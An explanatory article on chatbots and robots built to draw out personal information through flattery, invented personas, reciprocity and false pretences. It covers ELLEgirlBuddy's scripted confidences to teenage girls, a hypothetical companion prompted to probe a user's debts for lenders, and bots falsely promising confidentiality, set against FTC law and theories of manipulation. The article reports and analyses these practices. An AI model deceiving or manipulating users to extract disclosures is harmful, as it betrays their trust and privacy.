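# Chatbots and robots designed to draw out personal information by manipulation or deception

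## How drawing information out differs from collecting it unnoticed

Companies, and sometimes fraudsters, build chatbots and robots that get people to talk about themselves. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Often people benefit from sharing this information. For example, a debt adviser's chatbot can't help someone unless they tell it what they owe. Other designs use friendliness, flattery or pretence to draw out facts that people would have withheld if they had known who wanted them and why. By 2001, marketers were trying such designs on the instant-messaging services that teenagers used. Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants, now raise the same concern, as do talking toys and household robots. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have written about the practice for two decades but haven't settled what makes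 it wrong or how often it is wrong.

Personal information is any information about a person who is identifiable from that information alone or in combination with other records. It includes a person's name, debts, diagnoses and crushes, as well as guesses about any of these once a company attaches them to the person's account.

Elicitation is getting a person to state information through what is said or done in a conversation. The term is neutral. Doctors elicit symptoms and journalists elicit stories, and the people who answer are often glad that someone asked. Passive collection is recording or inferring information, without asking for it, from behaviour such as which pages a person opens, how long she stays on them and where her phone is at night.

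Some terms describe methods of elicitation. Social engineering, a term from computer security, means using social and psychological tactics to get people to give up information or access. A caller who chats to a receptionist until she reads out a password is using social engineering. If he claims to be from the IT department, he is also pretexting, which means obtaining information by pretending to be someone else or to have another purpose. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) describes an automated case in which bots on the dating app Tinder posed as real people and tried to get users to disclose credit card details. Deceptive design, also known as a dark pattern, is design that leads people to believe something false and act on it. It can work without conversation, for example through a badly labelled button.

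Manipulation, in the broad sense, is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement, often unnoticed, instead of by giving reasons. The weakness need not be a defect, and can be loneliness or the ordinary habit of confiding in someone who has confided in us. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) adopt a stricter definition from the privacy scholars Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which requires the influence to be hidden from the person it affects. The choice of definition matters for chatbots in particular. Someone who knows that a chatbot's flattery is meant to make her reveal more, and who tells it more anyway, may be manipulated in the broad sense but cannot be in the strict sense.

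Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which has learned to produce replies by training on a great deal of text. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the user normally does not see. In a sentence or two of this prompt, the operator can instruct the chatbot to find something out without saying why.

### One debt, four ways to learn of it

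Suppose a company wants to know which of its customers are in debt, because lenders will pay for the names. One customer, Maria, owes £6,000 on two credit cards and has missed a payment.

A company can track a visitor's browsing without asking her anything. A script on its pages records that she read two articles about consolidating card debt and opened a repayment calculator at one in the morning, and a statistical model scores her as probably in debt. The score could be wrong, since a student writing an essay on household debt would visit much the same pages.

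The company can instead ask her on its store card application, which has a box for the total she owes on other cards. She can type the figure, round it down, or close the page.

A budgeting chatbot would learn of the debt because its task requires it. It asks what she owes, tells her that the repayment plan depends on the answer, and then asks about interest rates and whether anyone shares the debt. She mentions that one card is joint with her former husband. In this version, the company uses what she wrote only for the plan.

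Finally, the company can run a chatbot that hides why it asks questions. It is presented to Maria as a shopping companion, but its system prompt instructs it to find out through friendly talk whether the user has money trouble, and never to mention lenders. The chatbot remarks that this has been an expensive month for everybody and asks how hers has gone. She writes that she dreads the post. It replies with a line of sympathy and another question, and within ten minutes she has explained the missed payment, her former husband's gambling and the loan that her mother does not know about.

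| | Browsing tracker | Form | Chatbot that needs the fact | Chatbot that hides why it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company records while Maria goes about her business | Maria writes, at the company's request | Both, by turns | Both, by turns, but only the company knows the aim |
| What she notices | Usually nothing | The question and, as a rule, its purpose | The question and its purpose | The question, with a false purpose or none |
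| Whether the next question adapts to her last answer | There is no question | Only along branches that the designer wrote beforehand | Yes, as the plan requires | Yes, towards the hidden aim |
| How much detail emerges | A probability | A figure | The figure, the terms and the relevant circumstances | The figure, the story behind it and how she feels about it |
| Whether it concerns other people | Rarely, unless they share her device | Only if a box asks | Where they share the debt | Readily: the former husband, the mother |
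| Whether she can refuse or lie | There is no answer to withhold or falsify; she can block the tracker if she knows of it | Yes | Yes, though a lie spoils the plan | Yes, but she sees no reason to |

In principle, Maria has more control over the deceptive chatbot than over the tracker. She could change the subject, give false answers or stop typing, but she can't do any of this to a tracking script she has never heard of. However, she doesn't know the chatbot is deceiving her, so she has no reason to resist. The tracker bypasses her choice about what to reveal, whereas the chatbot leaves her the choice but gets her to make it on a false understanding. It is not obvious which is worse. A defender of the chatbot can fairly point out that she said every word herself, and a critic can answer that the chatbot is objectionable because it deceived her into saying them.

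The budgeting chatbot and the shopping companion could also send Maria the same questions word for word, and a transcript would then not show which was which. They would differ in their system prompts, in what the company has told her and in where her answers go afterwards. Maria can inspect only what the company has told her, and an outside investigator with only the chat log would not be much better able to tell them apart.

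More detailed records can also be less accurate. Graeff (2013), in *What We Should Do Before the Social Bots Take Over*, argues that social conversation differs from filling in a form because people joke, play with words and say things they do not mean. The number "6000" in a form is hard to misread, but if a user remarks that she will be paying off the sofa until she dies, a chatbot might record a long-term loan, and she would have no occasion to correct it. Experiments are needed to establish how much more people tell a chatbot than a form, but the chatbot's record will clearly contain more information about more people, and some of that information will be wrong.

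Forms can be deceptive too. *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots*, by Steeves and Kerr, examined the websites that Canadian children aged nine to fourteen liked best in the early 2000s. On one of them, Neopets, children cared for virtual pets and earned points for pet food by completing market surveys. A 2002 survey asked about breakfast habits and ethnic background and listed 60 possible interests to tick, including gambling, cigars and liquor. Children who registered could earn another 250 points by giving their old and new e-mail addresses to a service called Return Path. The site described the service as a way to stay in touch with friends, but its actual business was helping e-mail marketers. This design was deceptive and close to pretexting, even though it involved no conversation. A chatbot can also follow up on what a child tells it.

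### Where the boundary blurs

Real chatbots ask and record at the same time, although the example has so far kept the two apart. A company that runs a chatbot can keep the whole conversation and also store information that the user never stated. Graeff lists the time, the location of a phone or computer and, depending on the company's connections, purchase records. Even the well-behaved budgeting chatbot therefore gives its owner a record of Maria's behaviour as well as her answers. That record could show, for instance, that she only writes after midnight.

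Inference blurs the distinction further. Suppose Maria never mentions a debt, but says that she has given up the gym, is selling her bicycle and has letters she would rather not open. A model can guess from this that she is in debt. The chatbot drew the three facts out of her, but the company got the one it wanted by the same sort of guesswork that the browsing tracker used. A company might also do the reverse, using a browsing score to choose which customers its chatbot steers towards talking about money.

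It helps to ask of each piece of information, rather than of the product as a whole, whether something in the conversation got Maria to say it or the company took it from what she did. The chatbot elicited the gym and the bicycle, while the company passively collected the midnight hours and inferred the debt from both kinds of information. The distinction still holds even though a single chatbot will usually both elicit information and collect it passively. Maria's willingness to answer a question is some evidence that she accepts the company having the answer, but not that she accepts what the company works out from twenty answers together.

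### The buddy bots

The first large commercial trial of this took place on instant messaging, which was popular with teenagers in the early 2000s. In June 2001, the start-up ActiveBuddy put a bot called SmarterChild on the AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo networks. Users added it to their buddy lists as they would a friend, typed questions about things like news or films, and got answers in plain English. ActiveBuddy intended it only as a demonstration to help sell the software to brands. By May 2002 it had reached 8 million screen names (Woods, *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*, 2002), and at its peak it handled more than 4.5 million messages a day. The company removed it from AOL's network that summer, partly because maintaining it had become a distraction and partly because it drew more users than the bots that clients had paid for.

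SmarterChild's personality seems to have been a successful afterthought. According to Techdirt's *IM Buddies That Are There To Sell* (2002), ActiveBuddy said that its first bots only gave information, but that it soon found people wanted to chat. Chris Bray, the company's vice president of application development, said in a WNYC Studios radio interview that a bot used to say only that it did not understand a message, and that ActiveBuddy rewrote such replies to prompt the user for more input and keep the conversation going. *Early AI chatbot*, from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recalls that SmarterChild asked for an apology after an insult and gave the user the silent treatment until it got one. SmarterChild's logs showed millions of messages reading "I love you", from children or perhaps from lonely adults, according to *Virtual Elves*, in the programmers'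 magazine Dr. Dobb's.

Warner Bros. Records launched the chatbot LindsayBuddy in August 2001 to promote a 14-year-old singer who had not yet released an album. MarketingSherpa's *Teens Send 25 Million Messages to Warner Bros. Records* (2001) reports that 430,000 people added the bot within 60 days and that it averaged 346,664 messages a day over 16,699 visits, or about 21 messages a visit. Few people would have completed a marketing questionnaire of that length for fun more than once.

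ELLEgirlBuddy followed on 19 February 2002, for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*. Its writers made it a redheaded sixteen-year-old who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother, liked kickboxing and the colour periwinkle, watched *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and hoped to design handbags. It used the same spelling as its audience. According to Steeves and Kerr, it talked about family, school and the future, and occasionally suggested a look at the magazine. It also sometimes wrote about problems with its body image, which made it seem like someone a teenager might confide in. In one message they reproduce, the bot says it makes its own clothes, admits to a crush on its kickboxing instructor, mentions curling up with a book, and ends with "u?".

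That last syllable matters most because it invites the reader to return the small confidence the girl has just shared. Psychologists call the pull to return a favour or a confidence reciprocity. A real sixteen-year-old who answers has given away something true to a girl whom a copywriter made up.

The best surviving account of how such scripts were written concerns a sister product for an older audience, Kellogg's RecipeBuddie, which ran on ActiveBuddy's technology from October 2002 and recommended recipes and biscuits. In MarketingSherpa's *Kellogg's Tests Instant Messaging RecipeBuddie to Drive Consumer Brand Interaction Online* (2003), the team explains that it began with a full biography (35, married, two children, two pets, a suburb of Chicago) and then wrote more than 2,000 answers to suit. If a user asked the bot its favourite colour, it said yellow, added that its kitchen was yellow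 too, and asked for the user's favourite. If users did not know what to type, the bot could ask them a question, such as whether they were cat or dog people. It recognised returning users and greeted them accordingly. Each week the team read reports on the messages and looked for patterns. None of this was sinister, and the information users gave was mostly about food. But ELLEgirlBuddy used the same sequence of invented biography, small disclosure and returned question on girls who were thinking about their bodies.

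The bot was a commercial success. In *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002), a spokeswoman for the magazine's website said that more than half of the girls who visited the bot returned, and that it succeeded because teenagers who talked to it were "also talking to a friend". ClickZ's *IM*, a column for marketers, reported that the bot had received over 50 million messages and that between 10 and 13 per cent of users clicked through to sponsors. Both pieces count visits, clicks and subscriptions, but neither describes anyone selling what the girls had said, so the documented profit came more from the girls' attention than from what they confided.

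However, the confidences did go into a log, which troubled Steeves and Kerr. They quote ActiveBuddy's plan to develop user logs from which its agents could retrieve information about a person to understand her emotions, her schedule "and so on". The agents were to become "for all intents and purposes, actual friends" of their users, so a product recommendation from one would carry as much weight as a friend's. Bray said in the radio interview that the agents were meant to deliver information and services, not to be online friends. This is hard to reconcile with ActiveBuddy's plan, and the magazine's spokeswoman plainly favoured the idea of the agent as a friend.

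From the plan for user logs Steeves and Kerr derived a loop:

1. A girl talks to the bot freely, one to one, because it seems to be a friend.
2. The company stores what she says and uses it to make the bot better at imitating friendship.
3. She tells the better imitation more than she told the earlier one, and the new material goes back into the log.

They wrote that the cycle "could turn vicious", and "could" was the right word in 2005. The step from friendliness to disclosure is a claim about human psychology that experiments can test. The step from data to a better friend was the weak one at the time, because these bots clumsily matched patterns in a message to prewritten answers. ClickZ's columnist compared ELLEgirlBuddy to a slightly dim friend who never gets the joke. The cycle did exist, but it was slow, because RecipeBuddie improved only when people read the weekly reports and wrote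 new lines. After the team noticed that some users were typing in Spanish, for example, it added a reply in which the bot said it was trying to learn the language.

A large language model removes most of that delay, since it composes each reply from what the person has just written and can draw on stored notes of earlier conversations. Graeff had already described the same vicious cycle in 2013, before such models were in common use, and added that a bot could also use what a user's friends had disclosed and keep up an unlimited number of relationships, which no team of human marketers could do. Mishra (2025), in *Engineered for Attachment*, repeats the observation that Character.ai, a present-day companion service, appears to use self-disclosure to deepen intimacy and lengthen sessions. ELLEgirlBuddy used the same technique, though its writing was much worse. Olof-Ors and Smit also argue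 that humanlike chatbots let their owners extract data more often and of a more personal kind, but they infer this from how the business earns its money and did not measure it.

The loop also distinguishes a companion from passive collection, because the companion's improvement with data directly affects how willing Maria is to talk. A tracker also predicts her better the longer it follows her, but that does not lead her to open up to it. Any effect on what she reveals is indirect, for example if better recommendations keep her on the site longer.

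ActiveBuddy's chief executive, Steve Klein, defended the bots by contrasting them with spam. He called them a "fully opt-in, pull model", meaning that users come to the bot and nothing is pushed at them. Bray added that a bot explained what it was the first time someone greeted it. The interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, said to Bray that ELLEgirlBuddy told lonely teenagers it loved them if they said it first. Bray saw no harm in that and replied that it was a game and that there was not enough love in the world anyway.

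Steeves and Kerr were not persuaded. The closest the company's privacy policy came to stating a purpose was that it collected information "to enhance your experience", which they call disingenuous at best. They add that most users had no idea that ActiveBuddy logged their conversations and would have refused had they known. They cite no survey of the bots' users for this, and the claim may be too strong, since many teenagers might not have minded. Still, a girl can know that she is typing to a program without knowing what its owner keeps, and Bray's answer dealt only with the program. Their other complaint would stand even if the policy had been completely candid. The bot traded stories about its family and its body for the girl's, and this could plausibly be said to exploit a child's credulity, inexperience and sense of loyalty, which vendors were not supposed to do under a Canadian code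 of practice for online commerce.

This dispute already contains three views about whether it is wrong to draw people out. The first is that a chatbot's owner does wrong by deceiving people into talking, whether through a lie or a misleading silence about what the chatbot is or why it asks questions. The second is that exploiting someone's trust or loneliness to get her to talk is wrong even if everything she has been told is true. The third is that drawing people out is often good for them, because they may get help, relief or company from saying what they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

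## The view that the wrong lies in false pretences

People often ask one another for personal information, and adults may answer if they wish. On the false-pretences view, drawing someone out becomes wrong when the asker lies about who or what it is, why it is asking, or who will see the answer. People rely on these facts when they decide what to tell. Maria might tell a debt adviser about her missed payment, but she would not knowingly tell a firm that sells names to lenders. If the shopping companion hides the lenders' involvement, the company obtains a disclosure she did not agree to make.

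This view has practical advantages. A regulator can compare what a company told its users with the chatbot's system prompt and the company's records of who received the chats. If the regulator has the power to demand those records, the question is largely one of fact, and nobody has to measure how lonely Maria was or decide how much warmth is too much.

This view also allows honest persuasion. Hartzog describes Boxie, a little robot that an MIT laboratory designed to coax stories out of people. Boxie gave its name and its laboratory, explained that it was making a film for the laboratory's website, and offered a green button for taking part and a red one for sending it away. People talked to it largely because it was cute. On this view there was nothing wrong with that, and a rule against charm would also apply to good nurses and most journalists.

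### The deception test

American consumer law contains a detailed version of this idea. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) sets out three elements that every deception case needs. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Suppose Maria's chatbot tells her "this stays between us" while its operator passes the chats to lenders.

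The sentence is a false representation. A seller whose words have several reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false, so the operator could not defend itself by saying it only meant that the chatbot would not gossip to Maria's friends. The FTC has to show only that the promise was likely to mislead customers, not that it actually fooled one. None of the three elements requires that the company meant to mislead anyone.

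A better defence is that reasonable adults know companies keep chats, and that the privacy policy disclosed this to Maria. The FTC does not protect people from every odd belief, such as, in its own example, the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it. When a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC judges the product's effect on an ordinary member of that group, so it would judge a companion sold to lonely people by what lonely people are likely to believe. It also warns that fine print may not correct a misleading message. The policy Maria accepted weeks ago is therefore a weak defence for a promise the chatbot makes when she hesitates.

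Materiality looks easy to show. It covers conduct other than buying, so it can plausibly cover what Maria tells a free app, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material unless the company produces evidence that they are not. Survey evidence partly supports this. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive. However, they also found a stark gap between users' worries and their behaviour, which an operator could use to argue that Maria would have talked anyway.

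In 1983, the FTC justified its presumption about express claims with a Supreme Court remark that a business's willingness to promote its products suggests it thinks consumers are interested in what the advertising tells them. This makes sense for an advertisement that somebody wrote and paid for, but the FTC could not have foreseen language models. A chatbot may produce "this stays between us" without being instructed to, because people often write such things when a friend confides in them. If no one at the company chose the words, the reason for the presumption is much weaker, although Maria is just as likely to believe the promise. The FTC might then need a survey or testimony to show that the promise mattered.

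Campaigners allege that real chatbots make this promise. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups asked for an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, alleging that both companies let "therapy bots" falsely claim licences, experience and confidentiality. *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license*, a news item on the complaint, quotes one assurance, "of course everything you say to me is confidential", and reports that both companies' terms allow them to use chats for purposes including product development and marketing. If the allegation is accurate, this assurance seems to meet the test about as clearly as Maria's imaginary one does.

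### The hidden listener

In a Wizard-of-Oz setup, a robot or program seems to act by itself while a hidden person controls some or all of what it does. Hartzog quotes two robot researchers, Jacqueline Kory Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal, who warn that people may not realise a human is listening and may tell the robot sensitive things they would not tell a human. They may feel betrayed when they find out.

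Hartzog compares secretly operating a machine with pretexting, which the FTC already regards as generally deceptive when someone uses it to get personal information. In the case he cites, *FTC v. Rapp*, the FTC described callers who posed as account holders so that banks would give them financial details, which they then sold. On Hartzog's account, the core of the offence is obtaining information by pretending to be someone more likely to be entrusted with it. A hidden operator similarly poses as a machine with nobody behind it, which is more likely to be entrusted with the information. In both cases, the person would not have received the information if they had been honest about who they were. Hartzog puts the comparison as a question and does not claim that a court would accept it.

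An important difference between the two cases is who is deceived. The caller deceives the bank, and the customer whose money it is takes no part in the conversation, whereas the robot's operator deceives the person whose secrets are at stake. The false-pretences view is meant to protect her judgement about whom to tell, and the hidden operator corrupts that judgement directly. On this view, the robot case therefore seems at least as serious, though a defender could say it is less bad because she was free to keep quiet.

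Few commercial chatbots now need a hidden person to type the replies, but many have people who may read the chats later. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that every provider reserves the right for humans to read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in the interface, telling them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. These findings show a lack of transparency rather than widespread abuse, and a reviewer who reads a chat later is not impersonating anyone. Still, the user may have told a stranger something she meant only for a machine, and Hartzog's argument about the Wizard-of-Oz setup relies on this same feature. In either case, a short notice at the right moment would remove the false impression.

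### Kinds of falsehood

A chatbot using false pretences can mislead Maria about whether it is human, whether it has feelings, why it is asking or who will see her answers. John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* divides deception by robots into three kinds, which also fit chatbots. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world outside it. In superficial state deception, it gives signs of a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or inner state that it has.

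| Falsehood | What a chatbot might tell Maria | Danaher's kind |
|---|---|---|
| About being human | "I'm Jess, I work in the Leeds shop" | Superficial state |
| About feelings | "I've been worrying about you" | Superficial state, if it is deception at all |
| About purpose | "I'm only being nosy" | Hidden state |
| About confidentiality | "This stays between us" | Hidden state if it conceals its own recording; external state if it misdescribes what the company does afterwards |
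| About other facts | "Most customers have told me what they owe" | External state |

Danaher thinks that a robot's show of feeling is usually not deception. He argues that we all judge whether another person's love is real by their behaviour, because nobody can look inside them and check. He denies that biology or a brain would be better evidence, since some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave normally, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. He concludes that if a robot's behaviour is consistent and complete enough, we should treat its apparent care as genuine for ethical purposes. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what robots are really like inside.

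Many writers on social robots disagree. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, insists that "simulated love is never love". Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey are among the researchers who warn that displays of emotions that robots do not feel leave users open to manipulation. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) goes further and argues that social robots necessarily deceive, because they work by prompting people to treat them as living, conscious beings. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish levels of deception. At the lowest level, a machine claims no human qualities. At the next, it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. Above that, it talks as though it had aims of its own and does not correct users who infer more. At the top, it claims emotions, beliefs or a lasting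 self, which Babel and colleagues consider permissible only in rare cases, such as talking someone out of suicide.

The disagreement is partly about whether deception must be intended. A designer may give a robot a sad face only to amuse people, without meaning anyone to believe that it is sad, but some people will believe it. Those who define deception as a deliberate act must call this an accident, while those who define it by its effect on the person misled can call it deception. Danaher does not require conscious intent, but he holds that the misleading signal must serve some ulterior purpose of the robot or a third party.

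If every machine with a face or a first-person pronoun deceives, the false-pretences view no longer clearly separates deceptive machines from others, which was its main attraction. A defender can reply that a pretence must be material, and ask whether the user would have told the chatbot less had she believed that it did not care. That question can be answered without settling whether a chatbot can care. The shopping companion also fails Danaher's own standard. He requires a robot's behaviour to be consistent, and allows that a robot that shows affection while acting against its user's interests may be a false friend. A companion that sympathises with Maria and tells lenders about her troubles is inconsistent in this way.

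Danaher reserves his harshest judgement for hidden states, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on filming, an example he takes from earlier writers. He calls this betrayal when the robot has become something like a friend, because friends owe each other loyalty and the robot is secretly serving a third party. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters. Danaher accepts the odd consequence that critics who think all robot friendships are fake will have trouble explaining the special wrong of betrayal, because it depends on the friendship being real.

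In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how far ordinary people draw the same distinctions. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films the guest. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a sofa will leave it sore.

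| Story | Kind | Called it deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead husband | External state | 55% | 62 | +23 |
| Secret filming | Hidden state | 73% | 78 | −75 |
| Sore robot | Superficial state | 55% | 60 | −39 |

The filming result supports Danaher. Of the 161 people who read that story, 111 also blamed the owner or manager of the property, as though they had asked the Cyrano question unprompted. The result for the robot that complained of being sore does not support him, because participants disapproved of the complaint and found it about as deceptive as the lie about the husband. But the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and most people would give some approval to a lie told to spare a sick woman pain. The study also measured what people think of deceptive robots, not what people tell such robots.

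### Which falsehoods change what people disclose

Lies about confidentiality and purpose are the most likely to change what people say, because people decide what to say based on who will hear it and how it will be used. The FTC already treats a false purpose as deceptive in itself. It found that encyclopaedia salespeople had deceived customers by misrepresenting why they had made contact, even though the customers learned the truth before they bought anything. The rule fits elicitation even better than sales, because Maria cannot take back what she has said once she discovers the lie, whereas a customer can still refuse to buy.

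Pretending to be human could help or hinder a bot in drawing out personal information. The Tinder bots had to pass as people because they lured users with the prospect of flirting with a real person. But Westlund and Breazeal's warning rests on people's tendency to tell a machine what they would hide from a human. A chatbot designed to draw out embarrassing facts might therefore learn more by disclosing that it is a machine, and a law requiring bots to identify themselves would not stop it.

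Danaher finds lies about the outside world the least interesting philosophically, since the ordinary rules about lying apply to them. They could still be very effective. If a chatbot falsely tells Maria that most customers have shared their balances, she may feel it would be odd to refuse. False feelings are the hardest case to judge. When ELLEgirlBuddy talked about its invented crush on a kickboxing instructor, it invited girls to talk about their own crushes, but a girl might have done so while knowing that a program cannot have one. In that case, she would have opened up because the chatbot confided in her, without believing that its feelings were real.

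### Drawing people out without a false sentence

The main objection to this view is that a chatbot can learn a great deal without lying. The shopping companion's remark about an expensive month may be true, and a question is neither true nor false. If only false statements counted as wrong, a copywriter could easily make the whole design acceptable by rewording what the chatbot says.

Defenders can reply that people often mislead one another with true sentences. The FTC counts an omission as deceptive when a company's statements, though not literally misleading, give consumers a reasonable but false expectation that the missing fact would correct. It judges the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A shopping companion that asks about money gives the impression that its questions are meant to help with shopping. By not mentioning the lenders, the company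 leaves Maria with an impression it knows is false. Danaher likewise counts paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, as a form of deception.

This reply saves the view but makes it less clear. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even of information that would have helped the consumer, so someone must establish what users expected. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers took them for native handiwork. In a chatbot case, the evidence would concern what users think happens to their chats, which can change. If people come to assume that every chatbot passes on everything, an operator's silence will no longer mislead them. The industry's bad behaviour would then have reduced what companies owe their users.

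It is also unclear how much an honest operator must disclose. Hartzog asks whether a robot sales assistant should have to reveal that its cuteness is a tool for extracting information and, if not, whether there is any limit to how far companies may exploit people's feelings towards robots. Requiring this disclosure would stretch the idea of false pretences, since the customer can see that the robot is cute and may have guessed why. A narrower duty would be to reveal the system's instructions. According to Babel and colleagues, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that AI systems disclose their prompts, among other things. If Maria had seen the companion's prompt, she would have known why it kept asking about money.

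An operator could accept all these duties. Its chatbot could begin by telling Maria that it works for lenders, that they will read what she writes and that it has no feelings, and then ask how she has been sleeping. Many people would close the window, but someone lonely enough might stay and tell it everything, because its sympathy could still work on them. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues trigger reactions directly and require no false belief. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues instead that a robot can instil a false impression even in people who were told the truth beforehand. On either account, the sympathy could work despite the disclosures, and someone who thinks the wrong lies only in what the company hides or misstates would have no complaint left.

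## The view that exploiting trust is wrong even without a lie

Some writers would still object to the lenders' candid chatbot, because they think a company wrongs a lonely woman when it builds a machine to exploit her loneliness, whatever the machine told her first. Hartzog quotes the law professor Ian Kerr, who warned in 2004 that some online businesses were using software built on cognitive science to "garner trust where no such trust is warranted". Kerr's warning applies even if the companies say nothing false, because the fault lies in how they win the trust.

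A designer can exploit loneliness or politeness. Ignoring a kind question feels rude, and reciprocity works in the same way. The same writers also object to what may happen afterwards. People who confide in someone give that person some power over them, and using that power against them seems wrong even if nobody promised not to.

A fair test of this view requires a chatbot that tells no lies. Suppose Maria lives alone and talks most evenings to a free companion chatbot. Its opening screen states in large type that it is a program without feelings, and that the company keeps the chats and uses them to choose advertisements. This is all true, and Maria has read it. The chatbot asks about her day and remembers that her mother has been ill. One evening she writes that she is too frightened to open a letter from the bank. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and an advertisement for a high-interest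 loan appears below.

### Influence that a person does not see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the other person, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative. Unlike a coerced person, a manipulated person does not understand what she did and why, because someone has interfered with how she made up her mind.

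They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing and weigh it. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides to stay sober, they have manipulated her, even though the articles may be accurate and she agrees that she should not drink. On this account, manipulation requires neither a false belief nor a bad outcome.

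Deception is therefore only one way to manipulate someone. In another example, someone arguing with his partner knows she still feels guilty about something from last week, and mentions it in passing to wear down her resolve. A companion with a record of Maria's evenings could do much the same by asking after her mother just before it asks about money.

It is often impossible to show that a particular person's decision changed, so Susser and colleagues suggest judging practices instead. They call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Such practices hide the influence, exploit a weakness and target individuals, although only hiding the influence is necessary. Their clearest case comes from a 2017 newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document. According to the report, the company could tell when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed",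 "defeated" or "useless", and advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting. It would have had to infer these moods from posts and pictures, whereas a companion chatbot or robot can ask users how they feel.

Maria knows that her chats select advertisements, so it is not obvious that anything is hidden from her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that it is hard to say how much of an influence must be visible before it stops being hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it contradicts them. Smokers, for example, can guess why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would take up drinking, the smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

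By this standard, much depends on how the advertising works. Maria probably assumes that if she mentions gardening, she will see advertisements for spades. Matching advertisements to topics is consistent with that assumption. But if the company saves loan advertisements for evenings when she is frightened, or has the companion steer her towards her bills because lenders pay well, the influence is hidden despite the opening screen.

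The false-pretences view would give a similar verdict, since the company's partial candour has left Maria with a false impression. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it always involves deception in a broad sense, because the manipulator misleads people about his aims or methods. Defending the view that exploitation is wrong even without deception therefore requires cases in which the influence is not hidden.

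### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Klenk thinks there are many such cases. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that he and her mother "will be sick with fear" if she visits New York. She can see that he means to make her feel guilty, but she cancels the trip anyway. In another, an online marketing specialist who is about to turn thirty starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If a companion answered Maria's "goodnight" by pleading with her to stay and say what is wrong, its purpose would be just as obvious.

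Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips and temptations are manipulation. They argue that if the person could not resist, she was coerced, and if she could have resisted but did not, she acted on bad reasons but made her own decision. Neither description fits Maria well. Nobody has coerced her, since she can close the app. She may have stayed for a bad reason, but that description leaves out that the company used the plea because lonely people find it hard to refuse.

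Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. Suppose a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. If manipulation must stay hidden, the salesman has not manipulated a buyer who sees through him, even though his words and aim are the same. Klenk adds that this shifts part of the blame onto victims who fail to notice, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should restrain companies. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by judging the salesman's practice, whether or not this buyer noticed. However, they would still have no objection to baby advertisements that the target fully understands.

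Ordinary usage supports Klenk's view, since people commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, both are hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, along with trickery. Robert Noggle proposes that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. Maria made the second kind of mistake if she had resolved never to mention her mother's secret loan and the companion's pleading wore her down. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case. He lists features that affect how manipulative an influence is, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and accepts that there is no sharp boundary.

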